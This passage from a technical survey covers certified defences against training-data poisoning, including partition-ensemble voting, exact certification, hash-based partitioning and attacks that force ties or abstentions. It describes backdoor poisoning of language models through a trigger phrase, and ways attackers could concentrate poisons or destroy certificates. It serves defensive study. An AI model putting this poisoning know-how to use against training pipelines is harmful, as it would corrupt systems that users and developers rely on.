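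Run-Off Election (Rezaei et al., 2023) adds a second round to DPA's vote. Each base classifier votes again, for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher, so classifiers that first voted for an eliminated class still influence the result.

Suppose 50 base classifiers cast 20 votes for cat, 16 for dog, 8 for frog and one each for six other classes. DPA's radius is ⌊(20 − 16) / 2⌋ = 2. Of the 14 classifiers that voted for neither cat nor dog, suppose 12 rank cat above dog, so cat wins the run-off by 32 to 18. An attacker needs eight poisons to make dog win the second round. Seven are enough to keep cat out of that round, by moving seven votes from cat to frog, which leaves dog with 16, frog with 15 and cat with 13. With six, cat and frog tie at 14 and cat advances because it has the smaller index. If no other class comes close to beating cat in a run-off, the run-off method's radius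 is 6, three times DPA's.

A run-off can certify a much larger share of outputs when there are many classes to split the vote, as in language models, where every possible next token is a class. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests with 20 copies of Gemma2-2B, plain DPA certified 45.23% of first tokens as stable against five poisons, and DPA with a run-off certified 90.62%. For OLMo-1B at nine poisons, the run-off raised the share from 45.54% to 62.01%.

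### How many label flips a vote really takes

Both methods still treat each base classifier as a black box that one poisoned sample can control. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* drops this assumption for attackers who can change labels but not images. Its method, EnsembleCert, first works out how many label flips it takes to switch each base classifier to each possible class. It then finds the combination of switches that changes the ensemble's prediction with the fewest label flips.

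Suppose an ensemble of five base classifiers casts four votes for cat and one for dog, the only two classes. The attacker has to switch two votes. DPA counts one flip for each switched vote, so it certifies a radius of 1. If the four classifiers that vote for cat actually take 3, 5, 8 and 9 flips to switch, the smallest successful attack needs 3 + 5 = 8 flips, and the actual radius is 7.

With many classes and partitions, there are too many combinations to try them all. EnsembleCert instead computes the least poisoning needed for each rival class to overtake the current winner, ignoring the remaining classes. This gives the same radius, because if a third class took the lead first, the prediction would already have changed. The simplified task is a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly at this size.

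The harder step is finding the fewest label flips that would cause each switch. The main experiments use infinitely wide neural networks, whose training is mathematically equivalent to kernel methods, a simpler class of techniques. With a suitable setting, such a network's prediction reduces to a vote of the training labels, each weighted by its image's similarity to the test input. With two classes, an attacker needs the fewest flips by starting with the label that contributes most to the current answer and working down until the answer changes.

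On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 label flips with ten partitions. The older certificate reached a median of 173 with 1,000 partitions and the same kind of base classifier. The paper's headline result, up to 26.5% more certified flips with a hundredth of the partitions, comes from this comparison. With ten partitions, the older certificate can never exceed a radius of 5, so it leaves nearly all of this robustness uncertified.

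The comparison uses the same type of base classifier throughout. Levine and Feizi's networks, with 1,000 partitions and the older certificate, reached a median of 392 label flips on CIFAR-10. EnsembleCert therefore shows how loose the older certificate can be for a particular model, but ten partitions don't necessarily beat 1,000 when the defender can choose the model.

The certificate is looser when label flips are less likely to change the base classifiers' predictions. The figure of 219 flips came from strongly regularized models, which training discourages from fitting individual examples closely. With weak regularization, a few flips could change a base classifier's prediction even in a large partition, and EnsembleCert did little better than DPA. Its advantage also disappeared with very small partitions, because a classifier trained on 50 labels may well change its prediction when one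 of them changes. In both conditions, DPA's worst-case assumption is close to accurate.

The paper also reports an upper limit on the radius, found by identifying sets of flips that would work. In most of the experiments, this limit was nearly equal to the certified radius. For these models, then, an attacker with full knowledge could usually succeed against an input that EnsembleCert can't certify. The same isn't true of inputs that DPA can't certify.

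These results cover only label flips. An attacker who can insert new images is stronger, and no comparable calculation exists for that case. The certificates are also exact only for infinitely wide networks, although the gap shrinks as a real network gets wider. In a test with ordinary linear classifiers, a looser bound on each one still improved substantially on the older certificate.

### Exact answers for very small models

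A complete method would determine, for every input, whether an attack exists. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) built one for models trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. They write the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one large optimization problem whose best solution is the most damaging attack possible. The problem uses yes-or-no variables for decisions such as whether to alter a given example.

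Each solution the solver finds is a real attack, and as it runs it also keeps a proven limit on how much damage any attack could do. When the best attack found does as much damage as the limit allows, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, but the inputs between the best attack found and the limit remain unresolved.

The solver runs out of time even on small problems. Sosnin and colleagues tested models with a single linear layer on data sets of 80 to 320 training examples, with a limit of one hour per problem. On a data set of 100 points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver proved its answer optimal only for budgets below six label flips. The guarantee also holds for only one starting point and one order of the training data. A CIFAR-10 ensemble has 50,000 training images and 50 networks with many layers, so this approach can't yet determine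 whether its uncertified images can be attacked. On small problems, it can show where faster certificates lose precision.

### Attacks on partition ensembles

For larger models, the evidence comes from attacks. Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels. They put a black square in the centre of some randomly chosen training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They then put the same square on all 50,000 validation images and counted how many the model assigned to class 0. The table compares a single network with a 16-partition ensemble, for a square 16 pixels wide and for a single black pixel.

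| Poisons | Large square, single model | Large square, DPA (k = 16) | One pixel, single model | One pixel, DPA (k = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 64 | 85.22% | 56.71% | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| 384 | 98.27% | 97.25% | 0.52% | 0.20% |
| 1,281 | 99.49% | 99.00% | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 3,843 | 99.76% | 99.61% | 80.89% | 2.13% |

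With 16 partitions, no certified radius can exceed 8, so every image in the table is uncertified at every budget shown. Yet 32 poisons with the large square moved only 22.51% of the images to class 0, and 3,843 single-pixel poisons moved only 2.13%. An image's lack of a certificate was therefore a poor guide to whether these particular attacks would work. But at 384 poisons, or 0.03% of the training set, the large square defeated the ensemble almost as reliably as the single model.

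The protection came with a large loss of accuracy on this data set. The 16-partition ensemble classified 18.29% of clean validation images correctly, compared with 52.53% for the single network. Wang and Feizi also used narrower networks in the ensemble to save computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partitioning.

Wang and Feizi attribute the ensemble's resistance to what they call poisoning overfitting, which means that an attack succeeds less often when the training set shrinks and the percentage of poison stays the same. A base classifier that sees only a couple of poisoned images can memorize them without learning that a black square means class 0. If the poisons are spread evenly, every partition contains the same percentage of poison as the full training set, so without poisoning overfitting the attack would work as well on each base classifier as on a single model,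 and voting wouldn't help. They point out that the effect depends on both the attack and the learner, and that attackers could look for poisons that let a model learn the pattern from fewer examples.

Ghitu and Wicker ran a comparable test on language models. They poisoned about 10% of a human preference dataset so that the phrase "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They measured success by how much more often the subject came up than with a model trained on clean data. For OLMo-1B and Tesla, the increase was 48.9 percentage points in a single model and 5.73 in an ensemble of 20, the highest figure for any ensemble. For Qwen1.5-4B and immigration, the corresponding increases were 40.5 and 2.9 points.

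A 20-part ensemble can certify a token against at most nine poisons, so this attack was also far outside the certified range. Some of the improvement may come from shorter training rather than voting, since a model that trains for less time may learn less of the backdoor. To keep the total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each ensemble member for 250. Testing one member on its own would help to separate the two effects.

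Neither experiment singled out inputs with narrow vote margins. Wang and Feizi attacked the whole validation set with randomly chosen poisons, and Ghitu and Wicker used one fixed trigger. Their success rates are averages over the inputs they attacked, so they come closer to describing an attacker who is assigned a target than one who chooses it. To test an attacker who chooses, a researcher would rank the inputs by vote margin, attack those with the narrowest margins, and place the poisons in the partitions whose votes could change the prediction.

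### What the attacker has to know

To plan such an attack, an attacker would want to know the target's vote margin, which base classifiers vote for the current winner, and which partition each poison will land in. Anyone with the training data and the code can compute all three, but an attacker without them has to guess, for instance by training similar ensembles on similar data. That may reveal which inputs have narrow margins, but it is unlikely to reveal how each of the defender's base classifiers votes.

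If one poison is enough to switch a vote, such gaps in knowledge give a weak input little protection. Suppose 24 of 50 base classifiers vote for cat, 23 for dog and 3 for other classes. A poison that lands in a random partition has a 48% chance of reaching a classifier that votes for cat, and switching that vote to dog makes dog win. With five such poisons, the chance of success is over 96%. For the photograph with 33 votes for cat and 15 for dog, the attacker needs ten poisons if they can place them precisely and about 17 if the poisons fall at random.

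If a base classifier switches its vote only after five poisons land in its partition, an attacker who can choose the partition needs just five to change the outcome of the 24 to 23 vote. An attacker whose poisons fall at random needs about 85 for an even chance that at least five land together in a partition that votes for cat. Control over placement therefore helps the attacker most when the base classifiers are robust, which is also when DPA's worst-case assumption is least accurate.

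### Can attackers choose the partition?

An attacker who knows Levine and Feizi's original hash rule, which uses the sum of an image's pixel values, can easily choose the image's partition. Making one pixel one level brighter moves the image to the next partition. With k = 50, the attacker can reach any partition with at most 25 of these one-level changes, brighter or darker, and nobody would notice them.

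Wang and Feizi argue that the pixel-sum rule was a reasonable choice for research but led people to assume, wrongly, that attackers can easily aim at a particular base model in any such defence. They propose multiplying each pixel value by a random weight before adding, and doing the arithmetic modulo a large prime. With two independent sets of weights and a prime just above 2⁴⁸, the chance that any two of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images share a hash value is about 10⁻¹⁷.

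That figure concerns accidental collisions. An attacker who knows the weights can choose which partition a poisoned image lands in by making small variations of the image and computing the hash of each one, since about one in k will land in the desired partition. Without the weights, the attacker can't predict where a variation will go, so the defender should draw the weights privately and keep them fixed.

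Even if the weights are secret, an attacker can concentrate poisons in one partition by using identical copies, because the partition depends only on an example's content. The attacker can't choose the partition, but five copies will all reach the same base classifier, and in the 24 to 23 example there is a 48% chance that it votes for cat. Removing exact duplicates before training blocks this attack, and a weighted hash scatters slightly altered copies across partitions.

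An input's certificate holds even if the hash function is public, because the proof assumes the attacker can put every poisoned sample in the most damaging partition. A hash that is hard to manipulate gives uncertified inputs some extra protection, but no guarantee.

### Which inputs are easiest to poison

An attacker can work out from the vote margin how many base classifiers to switch, but not how hard each one is to switch. For the kernel models in the EnsembleCert experiments, that difficulty depends on how much each training label contributes to the prediction. With two classes, let S be the total weight of the training labels in favour of the current answer, minus the weight of those against it. Flipping a label that contributes a to S lowers S by 2a, so the attacker needs the smallest set of labels whose contributions add up to more than S/2.

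Two inputs with the same score can require very different numbers of label flips. Suppose S is 10 for both. If the two most influential labels contribute 4 and 3 to the first input's score, flipping those two is enough, because their total of 7 is more than half of S. If the second input's score comes from 100 labels that contribute 0.1 each, the attacker has to flip 51. An input whose classification depends on a few close matches in the training data is easy to attack, even when the model's confidence appears high.

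In Xu and colleagues' experiments on ordinary networks, the images that clean models often got wrong during training were also the easiest to attack. Base classifiers trained on separate partitions probably disagree about many of the same images. If so, the inputs with the narrowest margins in a partition ensemble not only need the fewest votes switched but also have the votes that are easiest to switch, and the averages from the ImageNet and language-model tests understate the risk to them. This remains a prediction, because neither test's results are broken down by margin.

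Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on several kinds of classifier, including nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks, and observed that the more accurate methods might be more vulnerable.

### Whether published certificates help attackers

Ghitu and Wicker suggest showing certificates to users. In their example, an assistant prepares a bank transfer, and colours show how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter each part of it. Insecure details would be marked in red, so the user would know to check them by hand. An attacker who saw the same display would learn which details are easiest to change.

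*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and makes small changes to a trained model's input. A certificate for such a model guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the prediction, so the attacker can skip those changes and start searching just above that size. Cullen and colleagues found that attacks using the certificates in this way succeeded with smaller changes than comparable attacks did.

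This is only an analogy for data poisoning. An attacker who alters inputs can query the model, read the new certificate and try again within seconds, but a poisoner has to act before training, and the certificates appear afterwards. They help a poisoner mainly against the next version of the model, if the developer retrains on largely the same data with the same partitions. An outsider could then use a list of radii to find promising targets and a minimum number of poisons for each, without training a substitute ensemble. An attacker who already has the data and code would learn nothing new from the list.

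Exact methods can reveal more than a radius. In Sosnin and colleagues' approach, the solution that establishes the worst case is a working attack that specifies which examples to alter. The kernel calculation likewise produces the list of labels to flip. A defender can publish the resulting number without the list, or show certificates only to users who need to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

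## Ties, abstentions and lost certificates

An attacker can harm a certified system without making it give a wrong label. Suppose a bank's fraud filter handles most payments automatically but sends a payment to a human reviewer whenever it can't certify its prediction. An attacker could delay a rival's payments just by preventing the filter from certifying its predictions on them.

An attack on a voting system can have three outcomes other than a wrong label. It can cause a tie for first place, make the system abstain, or leave the answer unchanged but reduce its certified radius below the budget the operator requires, so that the answer loses its certificate. Losing the certificate does no harm if nobody uses it, but a system set to answer only when it can certify the answer will withhold it.

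### What different systems do with a close vote

DPA always returns a label because Levine and Feizi break ties by class index. Poisoning can therefore change the label or shrink the certified radius, but it can't force an abstention. An operator who wants abstentions has to add a rule for them.

Systems that estimate a vote by sampling may abstain for statistical reasons, even on clean data. The bagging ensemble of Jia and colleagues is in principle a vote over every possible random subsample of the training set, which is too many to train on. They instead train N models on random subsamples and use the vote counts to calculate a lower bound on the winner's share of the full vote and an upper bound on the runner-up's. The algorithm abstains unless the lower bound is above the upper bound. If two classes tie in the sampled vote, the algorithm picks one at random as the winner, but then always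 abstains because the bounds overlap.

The algorithm can abstain even when the votes aren't very close. By default, Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and allow a 0.1% chance of any wrong certificate in a test set of 10,000 images, so each image gets a ten-thousandth of that allowance. By their formula, a class then needs about 590 of the 1,000 votes to avoid an abstention if all the others go to a single rival. If the operator certified one image instead of 10,000, about 560 votes would be enough. The 0.1% limit applies only to wrong certificates, so abstentions don't count toward it, however many there are.

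The certified radius in this method protects the winner of the full vote, but the sampled algorithm may still abstain within that radius. On CIFAR-10, each subsample has 500 examples drawn from 50,000, so an altered example appears in about 1% of subsamples. If the full vote is 65% to 35%, the radius is 16 altered examples. Suppose the attacker controls the vote of every model trained on an altered example, and all these models had voted for the winner. Seven altered examples then reduce the winner's share to about 58%, and a sample of 1,000 models will fall short of the 590 votes needed to avoid abstaining more often than not. In this worst case, causing an abstention takes fewer than half as many altered examples as changing the label.

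The same weakness exists in defences against attackers who alter a trained model's input instead of its training data. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classify many copies of an image with random noise added. They return the most common label if a statistical test shows that its lead is unlikely to be chance, and abstain otherwise. With 100 copies split between two labels and a 0.1% error limit, the leading label needs at least 67 votes to pass. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their method abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

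Taking more samples nearly eliminates accidental abstentions but doesn't prevent deliberate ones. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can look within the certified radius for a change to the image that leaves the true winner with just over half the vote, and so make the system abstain at a high rate. To guard against this, they suggest a stricter certificate that guarantees the winner a minimum lead.

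Rosenfeld and colleagues' defence against label flips never abstains. It calculates bounds on the vote directly, without sampling. When the bounds are too loose to establish which label has the majority, it returns its best guess with a certified radius of zero. They chose this so that they could measure the classifier's accuracy when there is no attack. A label with a radius of zero may not be the true majority vote.

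### Base classifiers that abstain

In other systems, individual base classifiers abstain while the ensemble still returns a prediction. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) describes such a system, designed to cover the effect of a backdoor trigger on a clean model, which DPA's certificate leaves out.

PECAN partitions the data and trains one network on each part, as DPA does. For each input, it then tries to prove that no trigger of a given size could change the network's prediction. A network abstains if the proof fails. Let N₁ be the number of networks that vote for the winner with a proof, N₂ the number that vote for the runner-up with a proof, and N₃ the number that abstain. In the worst case, the trigger has already turned all the abstaining networks towards the runner-up, and r poisons turn r more. The winner still wins, given a favourable tie, as long as

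N₁ − r ≥ N₂ + N₃ + r,

so the certified radius is

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃) / 2⌋,

with 1 subtracted before halving if the runner-up has the smaller index. If the result is negative before rounding, PECAN guarantees nothing, even for clean training data. It still returns a label, because the abstaining networks' unproven predictions count when it picks the winner.

A photograph with 33 votes for "cat" and 15 for "dog" has a radius of 9 under DPA. If six of the networks that vote for cat abstain, the PECAN radius is ⌊(27 − 15 − 6) / 2⌋ = 3. Each abstention lowers the radius by one, just as a switch to dog would. An attacker who wants only to destroy the certificate can therefore try to make networks abstain instead of changing their votes. That may well be easier, since a network can lose its proof of robustness while its prediction stays the same.

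Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on EMBER, a malware detection dataset with 600,000 training examples. They poisoned 600 of the examples (0.1%) so that a trigger would make malware look harmless, and split the data into 3,000 parts. They counted an answer only if its radius covered the whole attack. An altered example counts as two changes, as in DPA, so the radius had to be at least 1,200, which required at least 2,700 of the 3,000 networks to vote for the same answer with a proof.

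| Defence | Malware passed as harmless | Malware detected | No certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.37% | 33.63% | – |
| DPA | 24.87% | 19.59% | 55.54% |
| PECAN | 1.18% | 21.39% | 77.43% |
| PECAN without the trigger proofs | 25.47% | 74.53% | – |

The last row shows that the ensemble detected 74.53% of the malware when Zhang and colleagues took the vote without requiring a certificate. Requiring one cut the share of malware missed from about a quarter to about 1%, but it also removed more than two thirds of the correct detections. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the operator does with the 77.43% of files that have no certified answer. Quarantining them stops nearly all the malware, while letting them run lets most of it through.

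### What a tie costs

Suppose the winner leads by m votes. Each switched vote narrows the lead by two, so if m is even, m/2 poisons produce a tie. If ties favour the original winner, changing the label takes one more poison. In the 33 to 15 vote, nine poisons produce a tie and the tenth changes the label.

If m is odd, a tie costs as much as a new label. From a lead of 17, eight switches leave a lead of 1. A ninth poison can produce a tie if it gives the runner-up a vote that belonged to a third class, but it could just as well switch one of the winner's votes and put the runner-up ahead. In general,

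- a tie takes ⌈m/2⌉ poisons, rounding up;
- a new label takes ⌊m/2⌋ + 1 poisons, rounding down, if ties favour the winner.

An attacker who only needs a tie therefore saves at most one poison. The saving is proportionally largest for inputs with small leads. A lead of 2, for example, takes one poison to tie and two to overturn. The effect of a tie depends on the system's tie rule. Under DPA's rule, the numbering of the classes decides whether a tie changes the answer. If the system picks at random, the attacker has an even chance of changing it. If the system abstains, the attacker has forced a refusal. Jia and colleagues count a tie as a successful attack when they prove that their radius can't be improved without further assumptions, so just beyond the radius their theorem guarantees only that an attacker can cause a wrong label or a tie.

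A single vote matters more than usual when many inputs are at the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested DPA with 50 partitions on GTSRB, which contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. At a budget of 24 poisons, DPA certifies a unanimous vote, because the worst outcome is a win by 26 to 24. A vote of 49 to 1 can become a 25-25 tie, so DPA certifies it only if the one dissenting vote went to a class with a larger index than the winner's.

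At 24 poisons, DPA's certified fraction was 14.27%. Finite Aggregation, which trains its base classifiers on overlapping parts of the data, reached 16.83% with eight times as many classifiers. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra gain at this budget to fewer ties, since 400 votes divide more finely than 50. The results at other budgets fit this explanation. With the same settings, Finite Aggregation gained only 0.09 percentage points at ten poisons and lost 0.81 at fifteen, so the 2.56-point gain at 24 isn't part of a general improvement. But the two ensembles contain different base classifiers, and the loss at fifteen suggests that this difference alone can shift the result by about 0.8 points. Finite Aggregation with sixteen times as many classifiers as DPA gained only 1.15 points at 24 poisons.

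A defender can also avoid many ties by choosing an odd number of base classifiers. For example, 51 classifiers cannot tie if only two classes receive votes.

### What a refusal costs

Suppose an operator has DPA answer only when the certified radius, computed from the training data at hand, is at least t. If the attacker has made at most t changes, every answer it gives is the one that clean data would have produced. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for PECAN, where the operator sees only poisoned data and an input that already carries a trigger.

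The rule protects the answers that the system gives but doesn't guarantee that it gives one. Each poison can lower the radius by one. Write ρ for the radius that clean data would give. After t poisons the observed radius can be as low as ρ − t, and the system is certain to answer only if this is still at least t:

ρ − t ≥ t, or ρ ≥ 2t.

Guaranteeing an answer therefore requires twice the radius needed to guarantee a label. With 33 votes for cat and 15 for dog, the clean radius is 9. At t = 5 this is enough to protect the label, but five poisons can change the vote to 28 to 20, which has a radius of 4, so the system abstains. At t = 4 the worst outcome is 29 to 19, which has a radius of 5, so the system is sure to answer.

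In the worst case, ρ − t + 1 poisons are enough to make the system abstain. Making it answer with a different label takes at least ρ + t + 1, because the new label also needs a radius of t. The table shows how both numbers depend on the radius the operator requires for the same photograph.

| Required radius | Poisons to cause an abstention | Poisons to get the answer "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Never abstains | 10 |
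| 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 1 | 19 |

Each time an operator raises the required radius by one, an attacker needs one more poison to cause a wrong answer but one fewer to force a refusal. Raising it is sensible if refusals do little harm, as when a person can look at the photograph instead, but it is a poor choice if the attacker's aim is to stop the system from working.

The argument relies on the DPA formula, in which one poison lowers the computed radius by at most one. It has to be checked separately for certificates with other formulas.

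### Guaranteed labels and guaranteed answers

The share of inputs that are classified correctly and certain to get an answer at budget t is the certified fraction at 2t. The table gives this share for CIFAR-10, calculated from Wang and colleagues' published results for DPA.

| Partitions | Budget t | Correct label guaranteed | Correct answer also guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 58.07% | 46.44% |
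| 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| 50 | 15 | 33.46% | 0% |
| 250 | 10 | 44.31% | 34.01% |
| 250 | 20 | 34.01% | 18.99% |

At five poisons, 11.63% of the test images keep their correct label in the underlying vote but have no guarantee that the system will report it. At ten poisons, this share is 27.08%. Nobody has shown that an attacker could make the system abstain on these images, and some of them may be safe, as with uncertified inputs.

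With 50 partitions no radius can exceed 25, so with a poisoning budget of 13 or more the system can't guarantee an answer to any input, even when the vote is unanimous. At 15 poisons a third of the images still have a guaranteed label, but an operator who enforces the certificate could lose the answer to any of them, at least when the attacker targets one image at a time.

Counting refusals can also change which ensemble is better. At ten poisons, 50 partitions give a slightly higher certified fraction than 250, but they guarantee a correct answer for only 19.36% of images, compared with 34.01% for 250 partitions. A defender who chose the number of partitions by the certified fraction at t, and then made the system abstain below t, would have picked 50, the worse choice for keeping answers available.

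The loss is smaller where the radii are large compared with the budget. For MNIST with 1,200 partitions, 92.11% of images have a guaranteed correct label against 100 poisons, and 86.45% also have a guaranteed answer. For GTSRB with 50 partitions and five poisons, the figures are 82.32% and 74.15%.

### The same factor of two in detection

Wrong answers can be traded for refusals outside voting too. For an image with a clean radius of exactly 5, six poisons may be enough to make plain DPA give a wrong label. If the system answers only when the radius is at least 5, a wrong answer takes at least eleven. A defender who counts refusals as successes can therefore claim protection against twice as many poisons without changing the models.

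Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general relation of this kind for attacks on a model's input. Suppose a system may reject inputs that look tampered with, and is robust in this sense against all changes up to a distance ε. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. Given an input that an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for a point that the original system accepts, and returns the system's label for that point. Such a point always exists, because the untampered input is in range and the system accepts it. Any point the classifier finds is within ε of the untampered input, so the label is correct.

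The search would take far too long to be practical, but Tramèr used the result to check published claims. For 12 of 14 proposed detectors, the reported performance would have implied a classifier far more robust than any known, which suggests that the evaluations overstated the detectors' performance. Impressive results reported for a poisoning defence with refusals allowed deserve the same check, which is whether they would still be plausible if claimed for half the budget with no refusals.

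### Learners built to abstain

Balcan and colleagues build abstention into the learner, whereas in DPA it is a rule that an operator adds afterwards. Their robustly-reliable learner gives each input a label y and a level η. If the true labelling rule belongs to the class assumed in advance, y is correct as long as the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the training data. A negative η means the learner abstains.

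For two labels, the optimal learner compares the fewest training mistakes made by any rule in the class that labels the input positive with the fewest made by any rule that labels it negative. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the best "positive" rule makes 3 mistakes while the best "negative" rule makes 40. If the attacker corrupted at most 39 examples, the true rule makes at most 39 mistakes, so it can't label the input negative. The learner answers "positive" with η = 3.9%. If the two counts are equal, it abstains.

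An attacker can't make this learner wrong at a level that covers the attack, but can make it less confident. Balcan and colleagues show which inputs are safe from this. An input is guaranteed an answer at level η against any attacker with budget η if and only if every rule that differs from the true one on at most a fraction 2η of the clean training examples gives that input the same label.

The factor of two is unavoidable here. Suppose two rules disagree about an input, and also about 20 of 1,000 training examples. Whichever rule is true, an attacker can relabel ten of the 20 to produce the same training set, in which ten of them agree with each rule. No learner can tell from this set which rule is true, so one that guarantees correct answers despite ten corruptions has to abstain on the input. In DPA, the factor of two comes from a worst-case assumption about the base classifiers, and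 a tighter certificate might reduce the number of lost answers. But Balcan and colleagues' limit applies to every learner that gives their guarantee. Allowing the guarantee to fail with a small probability γ raises the limit on the share of answered inputs by only about 2γ.

How often the learner answers depends on how much the near-correct rules disagree. For linear separators in d dimensions, with data spread evenly over a ball, the share of inputs with a guaranteed answer is at least

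1 − π√d (2η + ε),

where ε is a sampling error that shrinks as the data set grows. Balcan and colleagues give the example of nine dimensions, 1% poisoned data and ε = 0.1%, where the learner is confident on over 80% of inputs. With the same poison and sampling error, the bound falls to 34% in 100 dimensions, and from 230 dimensions upwards it guarantees nothing. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

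An operator can estimate this share without clean data. If all the rules with a training error of at most 3η on the observed data agree on an input, that input will get an answer under any attack with budget η on the original data. Balcan and colleagues suggest using this to decide whether a system is ready for a hostile environment, such as one where an attacker controls some of the machines that hold the data and can make the system retrain at any time. The same reasoning works for DPA. If the observed data contain at most t poisons and an input has an observed radius of 3t, its clean radius is at least 2t, so the system will still answer if the attacker switches to another attack of the same size.

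### Very flexible models

Blum and Saless (2025) explain in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* why the guarantee of correctness becomes useless when the class of rules is too flexible. If two rules fit the training data perfectly but disagree about an input, either could be the true one, so the learner must abstain even if the operator assumes no poison. A class that allows any labelling contains two such rules for every input outside the training set, so the learner abstains on every new input. A neural network large enough to memorize its training data comes close to this case.

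Their remedy is to work out how complex the true rule would have to be for the answer to be wrong. The user supplies a complexity measure and a poison budget b. For each input, the learner returns a label y and two complexity levels, c_low and c_high. Some rule of complexity c_low gives the label y and makes at most b mistakes on the training data. Any rule that gives a different label with at most b mistakes has complexity at least c_high. The label is therefore correct if the training data contains at most b poisoned examples and the true rule's complexity is below c_high. The learner abstains if c_high is no greater than c_low.

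One of their complexity measures suits problems where any labelling is possible. The complexity of a rule at a given input is 1 divided by the distance from the input to the nearest point that the rule labels differently. Suppose every photograph shows a cat or a dog, and up to b = 2 training examples may be poisoned. The third-closest training dog is at distance 5 from a new photograph, and the third-closest cat is at distance 2. If the two closest dogs are ignored as possible poison, a rule that labels the photograph "cat" can have its boundary up to 5 away, so its complexity can be as low as 0.2. A rule that labels it "dog" has a complexity of at least 0.5, even if the two closest cats are ignored. The learner therefore answers "cat", which is correct if at most two training examples are poisoned and the true boundary is more than 2 away.

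The learner's answer can depend on how much poison the user assumes. In another of their examples, the inputs are points on a line, and a rule's complexity is the number of times its label changes along the line. If the user assumes no poison, the learner labels one test point positive, which is guaranteed to be right if the true rule changes label fewer than nine times. With a budget of three, the label is still positive, but the guarantee holds only if the true rule changes fewer than four times. With a budget of six, the learner abstains. With seven or eight, it answers "negative", which is guaranteed only if the true rule never changes. With nine or more, it abstains again.

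For this measure, Blum and Saless also prove how much data the learner needs in order to answer often. If the true rule changes c times, a clean sample of about

(b + 1) · c / ε

examples, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to give correct, guaranteed answers on all but a share ε of inputs, with high probability. The changes must not be too close together. For a rule with four changes, a budget of nine poisons and ε = 1%, the expression is 4,000. The proof places a narrow interval on each side of every change and requires at least b + 1 examples in each. A rule with at most b mistakes must get at least one example right in every interval, so it has to change where the true rule does. If it is no more complex than the true rule, it has no changes left for anywhere else.

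These guarantees are hard to compute for realistic models. The learner generally has to solve a new fitting problem for each input. Blum and Saless found efficient methods for several measures. But they proved that the problem is NP-hard for a measure based on the margin between classes when there are three or more classes, so an efficient method for that case is unlikely to exist.

Blum and Saless's attacker can only add examples, which removes the factor of two. Their learner considers every sufficiently simple rule that makes at most b mistakes on the data it sees. Adding examples never reduces a rule's mistakes, so it can only remove rules from consideration, and the remaining rules agree on at least as many inputs as before. Blum and Saless conclude that the attacker's best strategy is to add nothing. The drawback is that the learner already abstains on clean data as often as any attack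 within the budget could make it. DPA has no such protection against forced abstention, because inserting an example can switch a base classifier's vote just as removing one can. If the operator requires a radius of 5, five insertions can be enough to make DPA abstain on the photograph with 33 votes for cat and 15 for dog.

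## Attacks that make a certified system stop answering

An operator who answers only certified inputs gives attackers a reason to destroy certificates. Researchers have shown that poisoned training data can do this, but the certificates in their experiments protect against altered test inputs, not against poisoning. Each one proves that no sufficiently small change to an image would change the trained model's label. The results therefore apply to poisoning certificates only by analogy. The attacker's motive and the harm caused by a refusal carry over, but the success rates may not, because these certificates don't limit how much damage a single poisoned example can do.

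### A backdoor that removes certificates

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023) studies systems that check every prediction and hand the input to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, when the check fails. To check a prediction, a certifier computes lower and upper bounds on the score each class could receive if every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by up to ε. It certifies the prediction if the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class.

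The attacker wants this check to fail whenever an image carries a trigger, which in these experiments is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in one corner. The attacker also wants accuracy and certified robustness (the share of predictions with a certificate, right or wrong) to stay the same on all other images, so that the developer does not discover the attack in testing.

An attacker who controls the training process, such as a supplier who delivers the finished model, can add a term to the training objective that pushes the scores on triggered images together until another class's upper bound reaches the true class's lower bound. An attacker who can only contribute data adds triggered images with random labels, whereas an ordinary backdoor attack usually gives all the poisons the same wrong label. The model can't learn a consistent answer from random labels, so it has little confidence in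 any class on triggered images, and the certifier finds no clear gap.

Lorenz and colleagues tested both attacks on small networks that read MNIST digits. When the attacker controlled training, certified robustness on triggered images fell by up to 85 percentage points. When the attacker also trained the model to label triggered images correctly, certified robustness at ε = 0.05 fell by 95 points to zero, while accuracy on those images stayed at 98.6%. On triggered images, a system using this model would withhold answers that were nearly all correct. It would seem normal on ordinary images, where 94.1% of predictions were certified.

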